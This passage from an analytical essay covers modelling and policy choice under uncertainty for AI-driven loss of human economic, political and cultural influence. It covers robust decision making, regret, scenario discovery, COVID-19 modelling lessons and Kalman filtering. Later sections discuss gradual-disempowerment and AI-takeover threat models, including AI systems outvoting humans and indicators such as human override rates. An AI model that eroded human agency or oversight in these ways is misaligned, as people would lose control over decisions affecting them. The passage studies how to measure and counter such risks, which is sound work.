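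GATE models the economy but not politics or culture, so it can't be used to rank any of the six couplings. It also doesn't model wages, so an estimate of the fall in labour's share of income, which would help set the direct pressure p_E, would have to come from another model.

### Deciding what to measure

If a parameter's total index is close to zero, the analyst can fix it at any value in its range and work on other parameters instead. A parameter with a high first-order index is worth measuring on its own. If the first-order index is low but the total index is high, measuring the parameter alone may do little to reduce uncertainty in the result, so a study should also cover the parameters it interacts with.

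The indices should be calculated for the outcome that the decision depends on. A parameter might explain most of the variance in the final loss by moving it between 10 and 30 percent, but have no effect on whether feedback sustains itself. The indices also don't account for the cost of research. A parameter with half the index of another may be the better one to study if studying it costs a tenth as much.

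In the two-link example, g_PE and g_EP have equal indices, so researchers should measure the cheaper one first. That is probably g_PE, because there is already some evidence on how the economy affects politics and almost none on the reverse. There is a 50 percent chance that g_PE is below 1, which would rule out a runaway without any study of g_EP. If g_PE turns out to be 1.5, the chance of a runaway rises from 15 to 33 percent, and the next study should measure g_EP, which is how strongly political losses affect the economy.

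## Choosing policies when the couplings remain unknown

Measuring even one link could take years, and governments will have to choose policies in the meantime. A model with unknown couplings can still help them, as long as they don't mistake its output for a forecast.

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), by Steven Bankes of the US policy institute RAND, distinguished two uses of models. A **consolidative** model combines the known facts into a substitute for the real system, as an engineer's simulation of an aircraft does. An **exploratory** model shows what would follow if a set of guesses were right, and the analyst runs it with many different sets.

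In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) describes a fictional military simulation whose builders include every detail that might affect a battle. It grows to several million lines of code, and the detail makes it look realistic, but nobody can test it because that would require a world war. Then someone finds a case where a small change in the inputs reverses the outcome, and the project eventually collapses. Bankes concludes that when experiments can't validate a model, no conclusion is safe until the analyst has looked at alternative models.

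### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, turned this idea into a method for choosing policies. **Robust decision making** looks for a policy that does reasonably well across many plausible futures, instead of the best policy for one predicted future. The analyst

1. lists the policy options, the unknowns, the measures of success and the equations that connect them,
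2. runs every option over wide ranges of the unknowns, in hundreds to millions of combinations,
3. searches for the futures in which each option does badly, and
4. revises the options and repeats.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century, with other RAND experts standing in for stakeholders. No fixed policy was robust. They settled on a policy that sets ten-year environmental milestones and adjusts its measures every year to reach them, unless the cost gets too high. It performed well under four different value systems. They then asked the experts to invent surprises and tested the policy against them. They present the study as a demonstration and make no specific policy recommendations.

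### Two policies compared

Suppose that direct pressure in the running model is 0.08, all six links have the same unknown strength g, and a government can choose between two policies. The **pressure cut** halves direct pressure, for instance by slowing the replacement of workers. The **link cut** weakens every coupling by a quarter, for instance through limits on lobbying and on who may own the media. The final losses are

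pressure cut: 0.04/(1 − 2g)

link cut: 0.08/(1 − 1.5g)

with a cap of 1. All the numbers are illustrative.

| g | No policy | Pressure cut | Link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |

The pressure cut is better when g is below 0.4, and the link cut is better above that, until g is so high that both fail. At g = 0.55, the link cut lowers each coupling to 0.41, which is stable. Halving the pressure leaves the feedback strong enough to sustain itself, and even removing 99 percent of the pressure would only delay the runaway.

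To compare the policies across all three rows, Lempert and colleagues use **regret**, the gap between a policy's result and the best result that any available policy would have achieved in the same future. For losses,

regret = loss under this policy − smallest loss under any policy

| g | Regret of pressure cut | Regret of link cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.54 | 0 |
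| Largest | 0.54 | 0.05 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the link cut. Lempert and colleagues use a less strict version of this rule, looking for policies with small regret in most futures and under most value systems.

Three values of g are too few for a real analysis. The pressure cut's largest regret is actually 0.71, at g = 0.48. Its loss has just become total there, while the link cut would have limited the loss to 0.29. Bankes warns that a few spot checks can easily miss such jumps.

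**Costs** can change the choice. Suppose the government can express a policy's cost in the same unit as the loss, and the link cut costs 10 points more than the pressure cut. The link cut's largest regret in the table then rises to 0.15 and the pressure cut's falls to 0.44, so the link cut is still the better choice, and it remains so until the extra cost exceeds about 25 points. Doing nothing also becomes attractive if both policies are expensive. At g = 0.2, for example, the pressure cut reduces the loss by only 7 points, so it isn't worth doing if it costs more than that.

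The choice of policy also depends on when results are judged. If the recovery rate is 0.2 a year and losses start at zero, the pressure cut has the lower loss for the first 26 years even when g is 0.55. Total loss then arrives in year 63 instead of year 41. A government that judged its policies after 20 years would therefore pick the pressure cut at every value of g in the table, leaving later governments to deal with the runaway losses.

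The analyst's next job is to look for a better option. Doing half of each (cutting pressure by a quarter and links by an eighth) seems like a natural compromise, but at g = 0.55 the loss is still total. An adaptive policy does better. Suppose the government starts with the pressure cut and adds the link cut only if the loss reaches 10 percent:

| g | Link cut begins | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never | 0.07 |
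| 0.4 | year 17 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 | year 11 | 0.23 |

If g is low, the government never has to pay for the link cut. But the calculation assumes that the cut works immediately and that people who have already lost a tenth of their political influence can still get it passed. Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives reasons to doubt the second assumption.

### Describing where a policy fails

An analyst can map a policy's failures when there are two unknowns, but nobody can inspect the results directly when there are fifteen. **Scenario discovery** searches thousands of model runs for a simple description of the futures in which the policy fails. Bryant's *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms* explains that the purpose is to let decision-makers design hedges against those futures.

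The usual algorithm is the **patient rule induction method** (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every run, then cuts a thin slice, say 5 percent of the runs, off whichever side leaves the highest proportion of failures among the runs that remain. It repeats this until the box is small. The method is "patient" because each cut removes so little that one bad cut doesn't ruin the search. The analyst then chooses one of the boxes produced along the way.

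*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) lists three qualities that the analyst has to trade off. **Coverage** is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. **Density** is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. **Interpretability** depends on how many parameters the box restricts, since a rule about two parameters is easier to use than one about nine.

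Suppose failure means a final loss above 50 percent. If direct pressure before any policy is exactly 0.08, PRIM would show that the pressure cut fails where g exceeds 0.46 and the link cut fails where g exceeds 0.56. With enough runs, coverage and density would both be close to 100 percent, because only g varies.

If direct pressure is also uncertain, and equally likely to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.12, the boundary becomes a slanted line and no rule about g alone is perfect. With g drawn evenly from 0 to 0.6, these are some possible rules for the pressure cut:

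| Failure predicted where | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| g > 0.44 | 100% | 88% |
| g > 0.46 | 96% | 96% |
| g > 0.48 | 86% | 100% |

A government would use the top row if it mainly fears a missed warning and the bottom row if it mainly fears a false alarm.

Boxes work less well when failure depends on the product of two couplings. In the two-domain model, with g_PE between 0 and 2 and g_EP between 0 and 1, 15 percent of cases run away because g_PE·g_EP is at least 1. The smallest box that contains every runaway is g_PE above 1 and g_EP above 0.5, but only 61 percent of the cases in it are runaways. A box that contains only runaways can cover at most 56 percent of them. PRIM will find the rule L ≥ 1 if it is given the loop gain L = g_PE·g_EP as an extra variable, but this requires the analyst to already suspect that the product matters.

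In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) tested how useful the output of scenario discovery is, through two behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Users preferred more accurate scenarios, which is a reason not to simplify these boxes too far.

### What governments have used for AI

Governments that plan for AI mostly use narrative scenarios, written descriptions of possible futures. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The scenarios combine six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation.

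The method comes from an earlier set of scenarios from 2023, which started with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, giving 32 combinations. The team removed those that didn't make sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps this method but rewrites the evidence. It leaves out new action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against each scenario, and it gives no likelihoods for the scenarios.

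This is the same idea as robust decision making, with five futures instead of thousands and discussion in place of equations. Narratives can include things that are hard to put into an equation, and officials can use narratives without a modelling team. But a department can't use them to calculate regret or find the point at which one policy becomes better than another. The six uncertainties also don't include how strongly a loss of economic influence weakens people politically. Two departments could read the same story about mass unemployment, assume different values of g without noticing, and reach opposite conclusions about the pressure cut.

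Simulation studies that put AI policies through the full process are very rare. Supporters of the method have only sketched how it could apply to AI governance. Among the models already discussed, Chen's 2,000 random draws come closest to the second step, though the main result is a count of crises rather than a ranking of policies. GATE can produce many runs but covers only the economy. No well-known study compares policies across a range of couplings between the economy, politics and culture.

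### Ranges, worst cases and wrong equations

Critics can object that the method implicitly reintroduces probabilities. The pressure cut beats the link cut in two-thirds of runs if g varies evenly from 0 to 0.6, but in only one-third if g varies evenly from 0.3 to 0.6. Counting runs therefore amounts to assigning probabilities, and the choice of range determines which policy wins more often.

Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret still depends on assumptions about g. In the regret table, the policies differ only at g = 0.2 and g = 0.55, and this rule picks the same policy as treating those two values as equally likely. An official who thinks 0.55 is very unlikely has no reason to weight them equally. The choice is also very sensitive to the upper end of the range. If g could be anything from 0 to 0.42, the pressure cut would have the smaller maximum regret, but if g could go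 up to 0.43, the link cut would.

Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. This is sensible when analysts are looking for a policy's weaknesses, but risky when the choice depends on each policy's largest regret, because a single far-fetched future can then determine the choice. They acknowledge this problem, which Savage had already described, and also that participants may lie about their views to get the result they want. They respond that people shouldn't decide by the rule alone. The analyst shows them where the preferred policy does badly, and they decide whether to accept the risk.

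That answer is good if the analyst reports the crossover at g = 0.4 as the main finding, because the crossover doesn't depend on the range, but weaker if the analyst only calls the link cut "robust". Regret also gives less weight to hopeless futures. Above g = 0.61, everyone loses everything under either policy, so both have zero regret there. An analyst who compared only the worst possible losses would rate the two policies equally bad.

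The most serious objection is that if the equation is wrong, it is wrong in every run. In the earlier one-equation model, feedback starts weak and then levels off. With a direct pressure of 0.08 and a maximum feedback strength m of 0.9, the loss settles at 80 percent if the government does nothing. Cutting m by a quarter lowers the loss to 47 percent, but halving the pressure lowers it to 6 percent, because the loss never gets large enough for the feedback to become strong.

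In the three-domain model, strong feedback was the reason to choose the link cut. Here, the pressure cut is far better even though the feedback is also strong enough to cause a disaster, a result that no number of runs of the three-domain model would have shown.

The remedy is to treat the choice of equation as another unknown and run the policies under each version. Lempert and colleagues say this is often vital but harder to automate than varying numbers. In this case, the adaptive policy does well in both models. In the levelling-off model, the pressure cut keeps the loss at 6 percent, so the link cut never has to begin. But a policy that passes every test may still fail for a reason that none of the models includes.

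### When to use probabilities

A probability-weighted analysis is better when the probabilities come from measured frequencies, as they do for car accidents or machine failures. It is also better when a government repeats a decision many times, because good and bad luck then average out. Governments have no measured frequencies for the automation of a whole society, and they won't repeat it many times.

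Probabilities can still help once the search has reduced the problem to one or two questions. Lempert and colleagues suggest asking at that stage how different the probabilities would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that g is either 0.2 or 0.55, and that the government wants the lowest expected loss. If the policies cost the same, the link cut is better whenever the probability of 0.55 is above 8 percent. If the link cut costs 10 points more, the probability has to be above 25 percent.

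This makes the elicited probabilities easier to use, even when the experts disagree. If one panel gives g = 0.55 a probability of 15 percent and another gives it 60 percent, both estimates favor the link cut if the two policies cost the same, so the government doesn't need to settle the dispute. If both panels say 2 percent, and they have earned some trust, the pressure cut is the better choice, although the largest-regret rule would still favor the link cut. If one panel says 2 percent and the other 15, their estimates favor different policies. The adaptive policy is attractive in that case, because the government can start with the pressure cut and wait to see whether the loss reaches 10 percent.

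## What early COVID-19 modelling shows about calibrating during a shock

In March 2020, governments had to act on epidemic models before researchers had good estimates of the main parameters. The most important was the **reproduction number**, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, one case leads to 2 others, then 4, then 8, while at 0.5 each round is half as large as the one before and the outbreak dies out. The threshold between growth and decline is 1, as it is for the loop gain L.

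In the running model with equal links, R corresponds to 2g, the ratio of each round of losses to the one before. When the links differ, R corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of the table of links. If no link is negative, this eigenvalue passes 1 exactly when L does. *The time-dependent reproduction number for epidemics in heterogeneous populations* calculates R in a similar way from a table of contacts between groups of people.

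An epidemic also has a limit, because it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model, new infections start to fall once a share 1 − 1/R of the population is immune, which is 58 percent if R starts at 2.4.

### Early growth did not determine R

Early counts of cases and deaths show how fast an epidemic grows. Researchers often infer R from this growth rate, as *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains, because they rarely know enough about a new disease to calculate R directly. But they then have to assume how long people stay infectious. In a simple model where infected people have the same chance of recovering every day (an exponentially distributed infectious period),

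R = 1 + growth rate × mean infectious period

If cases double every three days, the growth rate is (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 a day. R is then about 2.2 if people are infectious for five days on average, and 2.8 if they are infectious for eight.

R also depends on the shape of the distribution. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives a general formula that includes the one above as a special case. If the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause is always the same, R is instead e^(growth rate × that time), which is the formula in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*. The table shows R for a three-day doubling time and, in brackets, the share of transmission that a government would have to prevent.

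| Time between infections | Mean of 5 days | Mean of 8 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially distributed | 2.2 (54%) | 2.8 (65%) |
| Always the same | 3.2 (69%) | 6.3 (84%) |

All four values fit the same early growth, but a policy that prevented 60 percent of transmission would stop the epidemic only under the first value. The running model with equal links has the same problem, because we can estimate only the difference r − 2k from early losses, while the threshold depends on the ratio 2k/r.

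### What Imperial College assumed

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London published the best-known early projections on 16 March 2020 in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. They adapted a simulation built for influenza planning, in which people meet at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. They assumed twice as many contacts in schools as elsewhere to match how often children caught influenza in past pandemics.

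The modellers used early data from China to set a starting R of 2.4 and an **infection fatality ratio** (IFR, the share of infected people who die) of 0.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 to 1.4. They assumed, based on clinical opinion, that half of all critical care patients would die. Apart from population data such as the census, the main British and American evidence they used was the number of deaths by 14 March, which they matched by adjusting how many infections had started each epidemic.

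The report used values of R only between 2.0 and 2.6. Confirmed British cases had recently been doubling about every three days. With the report's mean of 6.5 days between infections, the two formulas above give R values of 2.5 and 4.5. The top of the report's range may therefore have been too low, although wider testing can also make confirmed cases grow faster than infections.

| Policy, with R starting at 2.4 | Deaths in Great Britain | Deaths in the US |
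|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Best policy for slowing the epidemic | about 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Four strict measures, two of them switched on and off as needed | 8,700–39,000 over two years | not given |

Each row gives the projected outcome under a stated condition. Ferguson and colleagues called the condition in the first row unlikely, so the projection isn't refuted because Britain never had 510,000 deaths. The ranking of policies was more robust than the projected numbers, and hardly changed when they varied R and the IFR.

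The report's conclusion that merely slowing the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals was only a few days old. Earlier British plans had assumed half as much demand for intensive care, before data from Italy and Britain raised the estimate. By simple scaling, even half the demand would have been about four times capacity, so the firmer figures on hospital capacity that the report also mentions probably contributed to the conclusion.

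### The same deaths from very different epidemics

Later that month, Lourenço, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*, fitted a much simpler model to deaths in Britain and Italy. They used only the first 15 days of deaths in each country, to avoid the effects of control measures, and varied the share of people vulnerable to severe disease.

| Vulnerable share | Starting R | Share of UK population infected by 19 March |
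|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25 | 36% |
| 1% | 2.75 | 40% |
| 0.1% | 2.25 | 68% |

All three versions closely reproduced the deaths. A rough calculation shows why such different epidemics can produce the same number of deaths. Britain had recorded 144 deaths by 19 March. If the IFR is 0.9 percent, those deaths imply 16,000 infections about 18 days earlier. With a three-day doubling time, infections would have grown 64-fold by 19 March, to about a million people, or 1.5 percent of the population. If the IFR is 0.09 percent, the same deaths imply ten times as many infections, or 15 percent of the population. The second epidemic would only need to have started about ten days before the first.

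Lourenço and colleagues concluded that both countries already had significant immunity, but called for antibody surveys to check this. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, thought the results supported only the call for surveys. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in another model. In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, several scenarios gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions but very different numbers of people infected or immune.

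Within months, researchers could use antibody surveys to estimate how many people had been infected. Ward, Atchison and colleagues (2021) tested more than 100,000 adults for *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* and estimated that 6.0 percent had antibodies by mid-July 2020, with 13.0 percent in London. Spain's national survey found about 5 percent, according to *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence in Barcelona and Catalonia (Spain) after the 2020 lockdown*. Antibodies fade and some people develop few of them, so surveys miss some infections. But even if the English survey had missed half, the true share in July would have been 12 percent, a third of the table's lowest estimate for March.

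Ward and colleagues estimated the IFR at 0.90 percent, almost exactly the value in Report 9. The match is partly luck, because their estimate leaves out care homes. Including them and counting all excess deaths raises it to 1.58 percent, above the top of Report 9's interval.

### Which inputs mattered in CovidSim

Edeling and co-authors (2021) later tested CovidSim, the public version of Imperial's simulation. It has 940 inputs, many of which played no part in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from the developers, they varied 60 of these inputs in exploratory runs and kept 19 for the main analysis, which took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

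Three inputs explained about half the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much social distancing reduces contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolate. The first mattered most only in the early weeks. The other two depend on policy and behaviour, so Chinese data on the virus could not have settled their values.

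The simulation amplified the uncertainty in its inputs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs and 0.61 for predicted deaths in the stricter scenario, roughly a threefold increase. In the looser scenario, it doubled. The average prediction in the stricter scenario was nearly twice Report 9's figure of 8,700 deaths, and a few unlikely outcomes were five or six times that figure.

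The distribution still clearly underpredicted Britain's recorded deaths. The simulated epidemic started too slowly, and adjusting the triggers for social distancing didn't fix this. Each scenario also held the starting R fixed, so the analysis couldn't show how much R contributed to the uncertainty. Edeling and co-authors conclude that varying the inputs isn't enough when the scenario and the model's structure are uncertain too.

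### Behaviour and the dispute over lockdowns

People cut their contacts when deaths rise and relax when deaths fall, so R depends on the epidemic it is used to predict. If, for example, R equals 2.4/(1 + D/100), where D is the number of deaths a day, then R falls to 1 when D reaches 140, and deaths level off long before most people are infected. In reality, deaths lag infections by weeks, so people react late and the epidemic can come in waves. *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2021) describes a simulation in which even a small reaction of this kind delayed the peak by up to 50 percent.

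The IFR also changed. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios* estimates that it fell in England from 0.67 percent in 2020 to 0.097 percent by the winter of 2021–22, after vaccination and the arrival of new variants. Even an accurate estimate from the first wave would have been about seven times too high for that winter.

Changing behaviour also made it hard to tell which policies had worked. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020) worked backwards from deaths in 11 countries to estimate how R had changed. They concluded that the interventions, and lockdown in particular, had greatly reduced transmission. But an earlier report on the method, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2020), states that the model assumes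 R changes immediately with each intervention rather than gradually as behaviour changes. If people were already becoming more careful, the resulting fall in R would count as an effect of some intervention. Separating these effects was hard because most countries introduced several interventions within a few weeks, and the delay between infection and death varies so much that a sudden drop in R and a gradual one can produce similar patterns of deaths.

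Soltesz and co-authors reran the original code and argued in *Nature* that the interventions had certainly helped, but that nobody could reliably separate their effects. Sweden had no lockdown, and in the model its ban on public events had a large effect that such bans didn't have elsewhere. Flaxman and colleagues defended their conclusions in a published reply.

Chin and co-authors (2021) compared this model with another from Imperial College, in which R depends on how much people move around. The second model fitted the data better, and its estimates showed little or no benefit from lockdowns because R was already low when they began. Lockdowns may still have helped, since they also reduce movement, and a model based on movement can't show why people stayed at home.

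The critics are right about the individual measures. The evidence that R fell below 1 is much stronger than the evidence about how much of the fall came from lockdown. Flaxman and colleagues' estimate that interventions prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May 2020 has the same weakness. It compares actual deaths with the deaths expected if people had never changed their behaviour, so it counts the effect of precautions that people would have taken anyway as an effect of government interventions.

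### Combining forecasts

Forecast hubs collected predictions from many teams every week in a common format and scored them against later data. For the US hub, Cramer and co-authors (2022) evaluated 27 models that predicted deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. A combination of the models, called an **ensemble**, was the most consistently accurate. About a third of the individual models did no better than a simple baseline built on the latest weekly count. Errors were three to five times as large at 20 weeks ahead as at one week ahead.

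Sherratt and co-authors (2023) found that the European hub's ensemble beat 83 percent of individual models on cases and 91 percent on deaths. Its accuracy for cases fell as forecasts extended to four weeks ahead, while its accuracy for deaths held steady. This makes sense because many of the people who will die in the next few weeks are already infected, while cases four weeks ahead depend more on what people do in the meantime.

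Combining models helps mainly when their errors differ, so averaging a dozen models of AI and society that all leave out political backlash wouldn't correct the omission.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Epidemic modellers agreed on the basic mechanism, in which infected people infect others and most of those who recover are immune for a while. Imperial and Oxford disagreed mainly about the values of a few parameters. Even so, CovidSim had trouble matching British deaths. This is a warning for modellers of AI-driven change, whose problem is harder because they also disagree about which feedbacks exist.

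Epidemic modellers also found out quickly when they were wrong, because small differences in growth rate soon produce large differences in case numbers. After three weeks, cases that double every three days have grown 128-fold, while cases that double every five days have grown only 18-fold. In the running model's first example, by contrast, losses after three years are 4.8 percent in a mild society and 6.4 percent in a runaway one. The US hub could score forecasts against some 4,000 results, from 50 states over about 80 weeks, though results from neighbouring states and weeks are far from independent. Yearly statistics on AI and political influence would give one country only ten results in a decade.

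COVID-19 deaths were hard to count, but the choice of how to define them changed England's infection fatality rate by less than a factor of two. In a fully automated economy, the loss of human economic influence can be 0 or 100 percent, depending on which of two reasonable measures is used. An antibody survey could settle the Oxford question because both sides accepted what it measured. Researchers would have to agree on what to measure before a survey of human influence could do the same.

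Data from many countries helped less than one might expect, because so many of them acted in the same few weeks. Governments could create the same problem with AI if they all introduce new taxes, retraining programmes and limits on lobbying within a few years of each other. Staggering these policies across regions would make their effects easier to separate but would leave some regions unprotected for longer.

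## Updating the couplings as new evidence arrives

A government that plans to cut direct pressure now, and to weaken the links only if losses grow, needs estimates that are updated as events unfold. Weather forecasters update theirs through **data assimilation**, a cycle that *Dynamic calibration with approximate Bayesian computation for a microsimulation of disease spread* applies to epidemics. The modeller runs the model forward to the date of the next observation, compares the forecast with the observation, corrects the model and repeats. Fitting a simulation once to past data isn't enough because, as *Data assimilation and agent-based modelling* points out, even a perfectly calibrated model of a complex system drifts away from reality over time.

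The simplest way to make the correction is the **Kalman filter**, which weighs the forecast against the observation by their variances (the squares of their standard deviations):

gain = forecast variance / (forecast variance + observation variance)

new estimate = forecast + gain × (observation − forecast)

new variance = (1 − gain) × forecast variance

Suppose, for illustration, that all six links have the same strength g, the current estimate is 0.40 ± 0.10 (one standard deviation), and a new study gives 0.30 ± 0.10. The gain is 0.5, so the new estimate is 0.35 ± 0.07, and the chance that g exceeds the critical value of 0.5 falls from 16 percent to about 2 percent. If the study's error is ± 0.20 instead, the gain is 0.2, the new estimate is 0.38 ± 0.09, and the chance falls only to about 9 percent.

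More evidence can also raise the risk. If the more precise study had given 0.50, the new estimate would be 0.45 ± 0.07, and the chance that the coupling exceeds 0.5 would rise to 24 percent.

### Correcting a number that nobody can observe

In practice, analysts will observe losses rather than g. They can still update g by adding it to the **state**, the list of quantities that the filter tracks. The correction is

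change in g = Cov(g, y) / (Var(y) + observation variance) × (observed loss − forecast loss)

where y is the forecast loss. If a higher g goes with a higher forecast loss, the covariance is positive, and a loss above the forecast raises the estimate of g.

How much a reading reveals about g depends on when it arrives, and a filter can't make that information available sooner. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.2 a year, the push from AI is 0.02 a year in every domain, and each reading of the loss has an error of three percentage points. Near g = 0.4, a reading in year 3 gives as much information as a direct study of g with an error of ± 0.9, which is almost none. The equivalent error is ± 0.34 for a reading in year 5 and about ± 0.10 for one in year 10.

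A large simulation has no simple formula for the covariance, so the **ensemble Kalman filter** estimates it from many copies of the model:

1. Start perhaps 100 copies, each with its own losses and its own g.
2. Run them all forward to the next observation.
3. Calculate the variances and covariances across the copies.
4. Correct each copy, adding a different random error to the observation each time so that the copies keep a realistic spread.

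The correction is linear, so it can go wrong near a tipping point. In the earlier one-equation model, a small difference in the feedback determined whether the loss settled near 0.11 or near 0.63. If the copies split between these two outcomes, their average describes a society that matches neither.

A **particle filter**, by contrast, leaves each copy unchanged and multiplies its weight by the probability of the observation under that copy. It then usually replaces low-weight copies with duplicates of heavier ones. The earlier comparison of g = 0.1 and g = 0.6, in which one measurement raised the weight of the runaway value from 50 to 52 percent, was in effect a particle filter with two copies. A single copy can soon hold nearly all the weight, so a particle filter usually needs many more copies than the ensemble Kalman filter.

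### What happened on a shopping street in Leeds

Ward, Evans and Malleson (2016), in *Dynamic calibration of agent-based models using data assimilation*, first tested the ensemble filter on a toy model in which people enter an area at one rate and leave at another. They generated counts from the model itself and added errors. When they gave the filter both rates, its estimates, which combined the model with the noisy counts, were off by about 3.4 people, compared with 3.8 for the counts alone.

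They then made the filter estimate the two rates as well. Its estimated uncertainty shrank steadily, but by the end both true rates lay more than two standard deviations from the estimates. The ratio of the rates, which determines the average number of people present, was nearly right (200 instead of 203.5). The symmetric running model has a similar problem with r and k. The result is worrying because the filter used exactly the right model, which nobody will have for a society.

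The real test was to forecast hourly counts of pedestrians on Briggate, a shopping street in Leeds, over 30 weekdays in 2012.

| Forecast | Typical error (people per hour) |
|---|---|
| Filter with 10 copies | 1,141 |
| Filter with 100 copies | 549 |
| Filter with 1,000 copies | 457 |
| Past average for that hour | 565 |
| Count one hour earlier | 519 |
| Same hour the day before | 436 |
| Same hour a week before | 330 |

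Repeating last week's number as the forecast was more accurate than every version of the filter. Ward and colleagues reply that the comparison isn't like for like, because their model didn't use the previous day's or week's counts. That is fair, but a filter for the couplings should have to pass the same kind of test. If it can't forecast next year's losses better than a simple extrapolation of this year's, its estimates of g deserve little trust.

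Later researchers have used these filters on more detailed simulations. *Coupling an agent-based model and an ensemble Kalman filter* applies one to crowds in real time, and *Inference in epidemiological agent-based models using ensemble-based data assimilation* calibrates an epidemic model from daily data. When the data imply more infected people than the epidemic simulation contains, the method has to choose which simulated individuals to change. A model of society would face the same difficulty. *Dealing with uncertainty in agent-based models for short-term predictions* uses a particle filter and estimates the parameters as part of the state, so that they can change over time. All of this work tracks short-term changes with frequent data, so it doesn't show that the filters would work with one reading a year.

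### What analysts could track

The labour share is the most established economic indicator, but it moves for many reasons besides AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest also measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These measures would track economic influence more closely, but someone would first have to define "major decision".

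Data on firms' use of AI arrive much faster. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks, and its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share using AI between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. This is evidence about the push from AI, u_E, but not about the loss, y_E, because a firm that drafts adverts with a chatbot counts the same as one that has replaced half its staff.

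For politics, *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (Skaaning and Hudson, 2026) describes yearly scores for 174 countries from 1975 to 2025, built from 155 indicators. Most scores come with an estimate of their uncertainty, which a filter needs. But the indices cover representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, and a country could keep its score on all four while officials let AI systems write most of its policy. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's role in policy and the courts directly, as well as the complexity of legislation. Complexity is a weak proxy for AI's role, because legislators were already writing laws that were hard to understand long before AI.

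In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, RAND researchers Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose metrics for any kind of group decision. In social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, a coalition is decisive if its members can together settle the outcome, and minimal if losing any member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

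On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal winning coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take one seat, four of the ten are still entirely human. If they take two, only one is. If they take three, none are, and the AI systems can outvote the humans. Each seat they take removes one human member, but the first removes the most all-human coalitions.

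The metrics have gaps. Moon and Boudreaux describe the end state of erosion as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice, but a human dictator would also fit that description, so the analyst must check who is in the coalition. Counting seats also misses what they call agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people choose from. For example, the count for a board with five human members stays the same even if software has already discarded every option the members might have preferred.

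RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) suggests simpler signs, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the recommendations have improved. Occasionally planting a wrong recommendation would help show which. RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would collect such data.

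There is less data on culture than on the economy or politics. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create and how common close relationships with AI become. *Who's in Charge?* found that 0.076 percent of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June.

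That trend may partly reflect who gives ratings, as the study acknowledges. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 300 are complaints about simple errors and 30 show signs of disempowerment. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the share of rated conversations showing signs of disempowerment rises from 3 percent to 3.75 percent. The data also come from one company's chatbot.

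Each of these indicators describes pressure or losses within a single domain. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power turns into political power. This comes closer to measuring the links between domains, but an analyst would still need to connect changes in lobbying with later changes in policy.

### When the instrument changes

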